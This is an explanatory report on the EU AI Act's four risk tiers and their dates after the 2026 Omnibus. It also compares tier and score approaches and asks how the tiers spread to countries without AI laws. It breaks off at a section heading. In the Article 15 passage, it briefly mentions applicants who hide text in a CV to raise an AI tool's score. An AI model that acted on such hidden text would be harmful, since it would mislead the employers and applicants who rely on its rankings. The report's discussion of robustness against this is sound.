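# How the EU's AI Risk Tiers Spread to Countries Without a Binding AI Law

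## The EU's four risk tiers and what stands behind them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a handful of AI uses, places heavy duties on a longer list of sensitive ones, requires transparency about some others and adds almost no rules for the rest. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, presents this arrangement as four levels of risk. Regulators in the Gulf, Asia and Latin America have written similar tiers into guidelines and draft laws. Public buyers and companies have written them into contracts and internal policies, often in countries with no general AI law.

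A risk tier, in the legal sense, is a category that carries duties or a ban. Copying a tier's name is easy. It is harder to establish who must act once a system carries the label and who can check that they did. The EU has elaborate rules for this, but those for high-risk systems, the tier that others copy most often, are not yet in effect because EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026.

### The Commission's pyramid and the text of the Act

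The four risk levels date from the draft law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided AI uses into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) presented them as a pyramid. The law itself is organized differently. Article 1, in the 2024 text archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, lists prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and rules for general-purpose models, along with provisions on enforcement and innovation. It has no "limited" or "minimal" risk category. The pyramid is a fair summary, but those terms are the Commission's, and a foreign rulebook with a formal "limited risk" category has taken its vocabulary from that summary.

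At the top sits Article 5, the list of banned practices. The Commission counts nine. Eight of them have applied since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- sorting people by protected traits from their biometric data
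- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places

The ninth ban came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Since 2 December 2026 it has outlawed AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the ban only if such output is the system's purpose, or is foreseeable and reproducible while reasonable safeguards are missing. So even a ban in the top tier can depend on how good a company's precautions are.

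Article 50 sets out the transparency duties for the tier the Commission now calls "transparency risk" and used to call "limited risk". People should know when they are talking to a chatbot. Companies that offer generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form. Deepfakes need a visible label, as does AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

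Everything else is "minimal or no risk". The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in this tier, including spam filters and video games. One duty still applies to this group, because Article 4 requires every provider (whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market) and every deployer (whoever uses it in their work) to support AI literacy among staff. The Omnibus softened the wording, so no company has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

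General-purpose models, the large models on which many other products run, have separate rules. The tiers classify uses, and one model can power both a spam filter and a system that ranks job applicants. The Act therefore puts duties directly on the models' developers. All of them must follow transparency and copyright rules, and those whose models may pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

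The table lists the tiers with their current dates. The fine ceilings come from Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide to enforcement. The percentages refer to a company's worldwide annual turnover.

| Commission's name | Legal basis | What follows from it | Applies from | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk | Article 5 | Ban | 2 February 2025; intimate-image and child-abuse ban 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
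| High risk | Article 6, Annexes I and III | Design requirements, a check before sale, registration, monitoring | 2 December 2027 (uses in Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products in Annex I) | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency risk | Article 50 | Disclosure, marking and labelling | 2 August 2026; older generators 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal or no risk | None | No duties beyond staff literacy | – | – |

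### How a system becomes high-risk, and how it escapes

The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the full classification rules. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I and must pass an outside check before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists toys, radio equipment and medical devices as examples. The Omnibus has since moved machinery from this group to its own sector's rules.

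Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are narrower than the area names suggest. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud, and it includes insurance only where an AI system assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health cover.

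Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but nobody calculates either for a particular system on this list. Lawmakers decided in advance which uses to include. Whether this approach is "risk-based" is disputed. Ebers (2024) argues that important provisions of the Act are not truly risk-based, and that the Act already contains the tools to correct this. A list has one practical advantage over a risk score that the organisation running the system calculates itself, because an outsider can check whether the system fits the text.

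The exemption in Article 6(3) weakens that merit somewhat. A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, and Article 6(3) recognises four situations in which this can be so:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
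- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

The provider makes this decision alone. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, enter the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission tried to use the Omnibus to drop the registration duty for such systems, but lawmakers only shortened the form. The duty matters because, without the database entry, an authority would have little way of learning which companies had exempted themselves, and so whom to ask.

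### What gives the label force

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets them, which the Act calls conformity assessment. For products under Annex I, this assessment is combined with the one that product law already requires. For the uses in Annex III, the provider normally does the assessment itself. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, only the biometric systems on that list currently involve outside assessors. Once the system passes, the provider puts the CE marking on it, the same declaration of conformity used on toys and kettles.

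The requirements are broad ("appropriate" human oversight, "high-quality" data), and technical standards exist to make them concrete. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Without such standards, each company has to interpret the Act itself and defend its interpretation later.

After a system is sold, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, take over the checking. They can demand documentation and order a company to fix a system or take it off the market. The Omnibus gave the AI Office the same role for systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It also gave the Office this role for systems whose maker developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and policing. The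 Office can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and order a company to explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

### One CV-screening tool, from classification to fine

Suppose a software firm in Singapore sells a CV-screening tool to a retailer in Spain. The tool compares applications with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist. The firm first sells it in 2028, when the high-risk rules for Annex III apply.

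The Act applies to a Singapore firm that sells a hiring tool to a Spanish retailer, because Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The retailer is the deployer. The Act would also apply to a recruitment agency in Singapore that ran the tool there and sent the shortlist to a client in Madrid, because the client uses the output in the EU. It would not apply to a Singaporean employer's use of the tool to fill a job in Singapore. The Act also excludes purely military uses and private, non-professional use.

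Classification starts from the purpose the provider states, which under Article 3 includes statements in sales materials as well as the manual. A firm whose brochure promises "your top five candidates" cannot change the product's classification by calling it a filing aid in the small print. Annex III, point 4(a), covers the product because it lists systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

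The firm might then try the exemption, but the European Commission's *Employment*, a collection of draft examples, classes a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. The ranking tool also evaluates individuals from their personal data, which looks very much like profiling, and profiling rules the exemption out. A tool that only sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database is exempt, and so is one that schedules interviews. (For the database, the draft describes a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory ones.) These examples are not final. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in July, open for comment until the 23rd.

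So the firm has to meet the requirements. For a CV tool they come to roughly this:

- Risk management (Article 9): the firm looks for ways in which the tool could harm applicants, such as marking down career breaks, and reduces them.
- Data (Article 10): it tests its training and testing data for quality and bias. Where no other data will do, the new Article 4a lets it process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, on condition that it deletes the data afterwards.
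- Documentation (Article 11): it keeps a technical file from which an authority can judge compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
- Logging (Article 12): the tool records its own activity, so that someone can later trace how a given ranking came about.
- Instructions (Article 13): the retailer learns what the tool does and where it tends to fail.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the recruiter can understand and overrule the ranking.
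- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the tool should hold up, for example, against an applicant who hides text in a CV to raise the score.

The firm also needs a quality management system. Then it carries out the conformity assessment itself, applies the CE marking and registers the tool in the EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before it is used to rank applicants, so a foreign rule that allows self-assessment is not weaker than the EU's for that reason alone.

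The retailer also has duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must tell affected workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system in the workplace, and must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. A rejected candidate in Madrid could complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and obtain an explanation of the individual decision (Article 86), two rights noted in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the amended law.

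The firm must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents, which under Article 3 include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of discriminatory rankings could therefore be reportable, as an injury is. The Spanish authority can ask for the technical file, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through that authority. If the firm had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead. The Office's powers over a firm in Singapore are somewhat limited because its inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, and the firm may have none there.

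Under the text in Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, a firm that breaches its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling once turnover passes €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €2 billion faces a fine of up to €60 million. For small mid-cap companies, the Omnibus applies the lower figure instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as firms above the small-business threshold with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. One with a turnover of €100 million would risk €3 million at most. This concession does not cover banned practices. Giving an authority misleading information carries a separate ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Member states must consider the economic viability of small companies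 when they set penalties.

### The Omnibus and the new dates

None of this binds a CV-screening tool yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, listed in Annex III, and a year later to systems inside regulated products, covered by Annex I. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch (2026), a Swiss site on data law. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and postponed both dates. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

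The European Union explained the delay in the preamble. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. Lawmakers concluded that enforcing the duties on time would raise costs to a degree they could not justify. The requirements themselves changed little. The EU lacked the standards and authorities needed to check compliance, and any country that adopts the same tier has to put them in place too, usually with fewer people.

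A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This applies to the type and model as a whole, so if the Singapore firm sold a single copy in November 2027, it could go on selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption may be of little use for software that changes every few weeks, and much will depend on what authorities accept as a "significant" change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

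In December 2026, a Spanish retailer can use AI to rank job applicants without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk duties, although EU data-protection law still applies. Regulators elsewhere that borrowed the high-risk tier in 2024 or 2025 were copying duties that no company had yet had to carry out, so they had no record of compliance costs or enforcement cases to study.

### What counts as having no binding AI statute

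A binding AI statute is a general law on AI that a legislature has passed and that is in force. The EU has one, although part of it does not apply yet. Guidelines, bills, decrees and single-sector rules do not count, however detailed, so a country that has only these is "without a binding AI statute".

This report counts three borderline cases as "without a statute". A bill that one chamber of a parliament has passed may be fully drafted, including its fines, and companies may already be preparing for it, but it binds nobody until the other chamber agrees and the law takes effect. A presidential regulation does bind at least those it addresses, but it comes from the executive, and the next president may be able to replace it without a vote. A central bank's rule on AI can be the strictest of the three in practice, since the bank can inspect and punish the firms it licenses, but it applies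 only to the financial sector. A lender under such a central bank may well face firmer duties on its credit-scoring model today than the AI Act's high-risk tier yet places on a lender in Madrid.

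## Risk tiers and risk scores: how to tell an EU borrowing from a common idea

Almost every government or company that writes an AI policy now calls it "risk-based". The phrase means that the duties attached to a system grow with the harm it could do, so a tool that ranks job applicants faces many more rules than a spam filter. The idea is older than the AI Act. In EU law alone it goes back to rules on environmental, health and safety hazards, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A regulator in Jakarta or Riyadh who calls a guideline "risk-based" may have drawn on the AI Act, an older standard, or neither.

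### Who decides how risky a system is

In a tier system, legislators assess the danger of a type of use once, in the abstract, and every system of that type starts with the same label. Annex III of the AI Act works this way. In a score system, the organisation that builds or runs the AI system rates its risk, usually by multiplying a number for the likelihood of harm by a number for its severity. Saudi Arabia's official guidance, for example, includes a matrix of this kind.

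Here is an invented example with four steps on each scale. Scores of 1 to 3 count as low risk, 4 to 8 as medium and 9 or more as high.

| Likelihood | Minor harm (1) | Moderate harm (2) | Serious harm (3) | Severe harm (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain (4) | 4, medium | 8, medium | 12, high | 16, high |
| Likely (3) | 3, low | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Unlikely (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, medium |
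| Rare (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, low | 4, medium |

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, use it to rate a retailer's CV-ranking tool. Tests suggest that the tool wrongly marks down about one application in 1,000. Ana considers how likely this is to happen to any given applicant and enters "rare". She rates a missed interview as a moderate harm, so her score is 2 and the tool is low-risk. Ben considers how likely it is to happen to at least one applicant in a year. The retailer receives 5,000 applications a year, so the chance is above 99% and he enters "almost certain". He suspects that the errors fall mainly on women with career breaks and rates the harm as serious, so his score is 12 and the tool is high-risk.

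Ana and Ben accept the same test results. They differ mainly over which event the likelihood refers to, which the matrix doesn't specify. Gasiola and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the AI Act's definition of risk. They warn that companies may pick whichever reading suits them, which they call "risk hacking". A company could also collect as little data on harm as possible and then report a probability of zero. Multiplying likelihood by severity has another flaw, because an almost certain minor harm and a rare but severe one both score 4, although few people would treat them alike.

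Real assessors disagree too. In the study behind *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts developers to consider how an AI application could go wrong, seven raters scored 895 possible harms (three raters per harm) for likelihood and severity on four-point scales. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

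A detailed rubric seems to help assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3, which is easier to judge than future harm. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one step of each other in 96.7%. One step can still change a label. In the matrix above, a severe harm scores 8 (medium) if it is unlikely and 12 (high) if it is likely.

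Assessors also probably do not always treat the two scales as separate. When experts rated AI responses for mental-health risks in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), their severity and likelihood scores correlated at 0.914. They likely formed a single impression of danger and used it for both scores. One rater consistently saw more potential harm than the others, so the choice of assessor would have affected the result.

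A tier system avoids much of this, but its categories may fit a particular system badly, and a dangerous use that no legislator thought of stays off the list until someone amends it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports Ebers's complaint that the Act's categories are inflexible and that providers largely certify themselves.

The Act also uses estimates of risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that it puts severity first: legislators banned or listed uses because of how badly they could hurt people, and probability mostly matters later, when a provider claims an exemption or manages the risks of a system already in the high-risk tier. To manage those risks, the provider has to score them much as Ana and Ben did. The Commission has published no method for this, although *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from CEN, one of the European standards bodies, may eventually supply one. The EU's system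 is still a tier system because the law assigns the high-risk label before anyone does the scoring.

### Where else the idea could have come from

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general standard for managing risk of any kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the standard's language to AI. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST is now revising the framework.

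NIST does not say how much risk is too much. Where no law or industry norm sets a limit, each organisation sets its own. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop while a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", so the phrase "unacceptable risk" in a policy may come from NIST rather than the EU. The two approaches can be told apart because NIST, unlike the EU, names no forbidden uses and allows work to resume once the organisation has the risk under control.

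In May 2019, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles that call for systematic risk management throughout a system's life. The G20, whose members include Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed them a month later. According to the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the EU was closely involved in developing these principles, so a government could have picked up some European thinking from the OECD without consulting an EU law.

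Canada began sorting its own government's automated systems into four levels in April 2019, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The level depends on a score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that wants to automate an administrative decision answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about the precautions it has taken. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. A project with up to 25% of those points is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher is at Level IV.

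A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions gets 15% off its risk score. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but good precautions lower that to 45%, which is Level II. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question chooses the option with the lowest score, so its risk score can be lower than it should be.

Once the level is known, however, the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* fixes the duties. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. No level is banned, but a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, before it can operate. At least one qualified expert must review a Level II or III system, and at least two must review a Level IV system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.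 The department publishes the review or a summary of it, along with the questionnaire results.

The closest forerunner of the EU's design is a German proposal. In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body the federal government had set up the year before, proposed five levels of "criticality", drawn as a pyramid. Systems at the bottom would need no special measures. Those at Level 2 might have to publish a risk assessment, those at Level 3 might need a licence, and those at Level 4 might have to give regulators a live connection for constant oversight. Level 5 meant a full or partial ban. The German commission asked the EU to put this scheme into a regulation. It wanted legislators to write general criteria, again likelihood and severity of harm, that anyone could use to work out a system's level, and it did not propose a list of high-risk uses.

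### What counts as evidence of copying

Two countries' rules may resemble each other because one country copied the other, because both copied a third source, or because both faced the same problem and found the same answer. Anthropologists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 about a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies.

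*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell borrowing from a common idea. It compares the public registers in which governments list their AI systems, checking each register's form for 23 possible fields, such as the system's name or its legal basis, and measuring the overlap between 120 pairs of registers. If governments were copying whatever was current, registers adopted at about the same time should be more alike. Pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others 0.504, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184). Geography also explained little. Chile and Colombia were the most similar pair, but Mexico and a mostly European database came second.

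Das and Guha conclude that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing. They write that showing how a policy spread requires evidence of links between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, a common professional network or policymakers' design decisions. For risk tiers, the usable evidence consists of dates, wording and what drafters say.

Canada set its impact levels in 2019, so they cannot have been copied from the EU's 2021 proposal. A 2024 guideline could have been, but its date alone doesn't prove it.

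Distinctive wording is more useful. The AI Act's definition of risk is poor evidence of borrowing because the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety has nearly the same one, as the entry in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* shows. NIST's definition also combines probability with the size of the consequences, although it counts good consequences as well as bad ones. Arbitrary details are better evidence, since two drafters are unlikely to choose the same one independently. If a foreign list covers credit scoring but leaves out fraud detection, as Annex III does, it very probably comes from the EU's.

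Such details can also show which version of the Act a country borrowed from. In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban social scoring only by public authorities. Wendehorst questioned that limit in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), and the final Act does not contain it. A country that bans social scoring only by public bodies may well have worked from the 2021 draft, though it may have its own reasons for the limit.

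Statements by drafters are the best evidence, although they need careful reading. The Commission's White Paper names the German five-level system, so the Commission knew about it 14 months before it proposed the AI Act. But the White Paper cites the system as a sign that member states might adopt different rules. The Commission had not yet proposed its pyramid of risk tiers. Its plan at that point, as the legal blog Inside Privacy summarised it, singled out "high-risk" applications by two criteria that both had to be met.

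Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the German commission, found many of its points reflected in the 2021 proposal. But she warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not distract from "very important differences", including the proposal's reliance on providers' own checks and its lack of rights for the people affected. The EU probably took the pyramid and the ban at its top from Germany, but changed many of the rules behind them.

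### Five features of the EU model

Applied to a rulebook from outside the EU, these five questions give a rough measure of how likely it is to descend from the AI Act:

1. Does it ban certain uses outright?
2. Does a list fix which uses are high-risk?
3. Does anyone have duties to fulfil before a system goes on sale or into use?
4. Can someone other than the provider check the system?
5. Is there a penalty for breaking the rules?

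The fourth question should be read broadly, because the EU relies on self-assessment and would fail a strict reading. A power to inspect should therefore count even if it applies only after the sale.

| Feature | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | NIST's framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Yes | No | No |
| High-risk list | Yes | No, a questionnaire score | No |
| Duties before release | Yes, from December 2027 for Annex III | Yes | Advice only |
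| Check by someone else | Yes, mostly after sale | Yes, from Level II | Advice only |
| Penalty | Fines | Measures under Canada's Financial Administration Act | None |

Canada's directive has the last three features, but it predates the EU proposal and so cannot have borrowed them from it. Governments that regulate something strictly, from medicines to lifts, tend to use prior duties, outside checks and penalties. These features indicate how strict a rule is more than where it came from. A ban is better evidence of EU borrowing, though the German pyramid also had one. The best evidence is the high-risk list, especially if its entries follow Annex III.

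A low count can also mislead. Official guidance carries no penalty of its own and cannot impose obligations before release. If a ministry translated Article 5 and Annex III word for word into a voluntary guideline, the guideline could score only two out of five and still be an obvious borrowing. The score is a reason to look more closely at the text, but it should not overrule what the text shows.

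### A scheme with three levels and no ban

Schemes that look vaguely European but have none of the EU's distinctive features are hard to classify. One is the guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in February 2024, which sorts AI risks into low, medium and high by the likelihood and impact of harm. Tomofuji (2026), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, a law firm's newsletter, thinks that the guide "may have referred to the European model to some extent", but notes that it has no prohibited category and does not define which systems are high-risk. Because the guide is voluntary, it also creates no duties before release, no outside check and no penalty, so it has none of the five features.

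The EU could still have influenced the guide, which appeared almost three years after the Commission's proposal. Its drafters almost certainly knew of the proposal, and they may even have studied the AI Act closely and decided against a banned tier. The test would miss that influence, because a deliberate omission looks the same on paper as a feature nobody considered.

But ASEAN built the guide's assessment template on a self-assessment guide that Singapore published in January 2020, before there was an EU proposal to copy. That is a documented link of the kind Das and Guha ask for. The three levels need no source, since most people asked to grade a risk would write "low, medium and high". On present evidence, any EU influence on the rest of the guide is a guess. Working papers or an account from one of the drafters could change that, particularly if an early version contained a list of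 prohibited uses.

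## How rules spread abroad: the Brussels effect and its rivals

The AI Act does not require any government outside the EU to write similar rules, so if ASEAN's drafters did take something from the EU, they did so by choice. The best-known explanation for why EU rules turn up abroad anyway is what the law professor Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU can export its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other countries.

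Bradford (2021) describes two forms of the Brussels effect in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book. In the de facto effect, companies adapt to EU rules to sell in the EU, then follow the same rules elsewhere because running two systems costs more. In the de jure effect, foreign governments write EU-style rules. Companies that already comply may lobby for them, and a government with few specialists may find it convenient to borrow a detailed text that already exists in many languages.

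Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a ministry can copy the risk tiers even if no local firm has ever sold an AI system in Europe. Bradford's conditions mainly explain what companies do, and they explain ministries' decisions less fully.

### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

Bradford holds that a jurisdiction needs all five conditions at once. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the fullest attempt to apply them to AI, and is based on the Commission's 2021 draft.

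The Brussels effect requires the EU to be too large a market for companies to abandon. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated its share of the global AI market at 15% or more. That is enough to keep most multinationals in, but they noted that many high-risk systems serve governments or regional markets. The size of the EU market doesn't affect a supplier that sells only to Indonesian police forces, for example.

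**Regulatory capacity.** The EU must be able to write workable rules and punish those who break them. This looked like one of its strengths in 2022, but the July 2026 postponement makes that capacity look weaker, because the EU blamed the delay on missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

If EU rules are the strictest, a company that meets them usually meets everyone else's. The EU's AI Act is stricter than having no AI law, but its high-risk duties for uses such as hiring do not apply until December 2027, so for now a company can apply abroad only what it has prepared in advance. The EU also isn't the strictest on everything. In March 2022, China adopted rules on recommendation algorithms that went beyond the EU's in some respects.

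Bradford calls regulatory targets inelastic when they cannot move away. Capital can leave a country that regulates it heavily, but consumers mostly stay where they are. A retailer cannot move its Spanish job applicants abroad, and the Act covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU. However, a provider can leave the high-risk tier and stay in the EU market by declaring that its system poses no high risk, as Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect*.

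One condition for the Brussels effect is that a product is impossible or too costly to make in different versions for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility and says it "does the most analytical work". Sometimes the law prevents a split, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete country by country. Sometimes the technology prevents it, and sometimes a split is possible but too expensive.

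AI products differ most in their non-divisibility. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington research institute, contrasts LinkedIn with a tool that analyses CVs. LinkedIn's systems for placing job adverts and recommending candidates draw on a network of users that crosses borders, so a change made for Europe would probably reach everyone. A CV tool works on local data and handles each applicant separately, so its developer can follow the Act in Europe and choose which parts of it to follow elsewhere. Making separate software for each market is also much cheaper than running separate factory lines, so Brookings expected a stronger effect on AI built into manufactured products.

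Siegmann and Anderljung turned the choice into an inequality. A company that stays in the EU will sell its EU-compliant version elsewhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is its revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and V₁ is the compliance cost that grows with sales there. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a looser version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that looser version, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

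Suppose, with invented figures, that the Singapore firm with the CV tool would earn €10 million a year outside the EU from the looser version. No AI law covers its customers there, so V₂ and F are zero. The compliant version adds a review step that some customers dislike, so revenue falls to €9.9 million, and logging and support cost €0.4 million. Selling only that version would therefore leave €9.5 million. If a second version costs €0.3 million to maintain, the firm makes €9.7 million by selling both. If it costs €0.7 million, selling both makes only €9.3 million, and the firm is better off with the compliant version alone.

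So the outcome depends on D, and D depends on how early in development the two versions diverge. A company can turn off logging by changing a setting, but if it had to retrain the model on different data, it would need two models from then on, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. The example also shows a problem for the theory. V₂ and F are zero in countries with no AI law, so the looser version costs least where a de facto effect would matter most.

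Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks AI is generally easy to divide into versions for different markets. Users can switch AI applications without losing a network of contacts, and developers tailor applications to particular customers, so he expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the social media market. Almada and Radu think the underlying models are harder to divide. Few companies can afford to build them, and a small developer that builds on someone else's model cannot have an EU version made. If they are right, the de facto effect should be strongest for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are separate from the risk tiers.

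### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung expected only some parts of the Act to spread beyond Europe. The high-risk tier covered an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and the Commission thought the tier's requirements would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system. A study the Commission ordered put the figure as high as 17%.

| Part of the 2021 draft | Will companies apply it abroad? | Will governments copy it? |
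| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps, if it reaches recommendation algorithms | Unclear |
| Bans on social scoring and live biometric identification by police | Probably not | Unclear |
| High-risk: products under safety law, such as medical devices | Likely | Possibly, and this could be the Act's most important effect |
| High-risk: hiring and worker management | Plausible | Same |
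| High-risk: remote biometrics, legal software | Perhaps | Same |
| High-risk: credit, education, policing, infrastructure | Probably not | Same |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Same |
| Transparency duties | Likely for some | Unclear |

The entry on transparency is worded more confidently than the paper's text, which at one point predicts only a very weak effect because companies can easily show a chatbot notice to Europeans alone.

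They expected other governments to adopt the Act's requirements for documentation, testing and human oversight more readily than its risk tiers, because many countries, including Brazil, would regulate sector by sector. But in late 2024 Brazil's Senate approved a general bill that sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The forecast seems even less suited to voluntary guidance, since a ministry can publish risk tiers without taking powers from any existing regulator.

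Siegmann and Anderljung also looked for evidence that the de facto effect leads to the de jure one, as Bradford suggests. Multinationals that must comply with EU rules anyway have a reason to want their local rivals bound too. They found one clear case, in which companies subject to an EU environmental auditing scheme backed a similar international standard, ISO 14001, which followed in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for a US privacy law after the EU tightened its own, but nobody has shown how much lobbying accompanied their speeches. Requests from a country's own companies are probably not why its government copies the tiers.

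### Four effects under one name

Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?*, complains that people use the term loosely and separates four effects. The CV tool can illustrate each of them:

- Extraterritorial application: the Singapore firm sells to a retailer in Madrid and has to follow the Act. Nobody outside the EU has copied anything.
- Legislative emulation: a parliament outside the EU models a law on the Act. Greenleaf's example is Chile.
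- Corporate adoption: the firm sells the compliant version to an employer in Jakarta, although Indonesian law does not ask for it. This is Bradford's de facto effect.
- International agreements and standards: the EU gets its ideas into a treaty or technical standard, and countries that follow that text take in EU policy at one remove.

The list has a gap for countries without an AI statute. A ministry that copies Annex III into a voluntary guideline has emulated the EU, but no legislature has acted. The list also leaves out contracts that cite the tiers. Both are de jure effects in the sense that a public body wrote them down, but they may not bind anyone.

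### Data protection as the precedent

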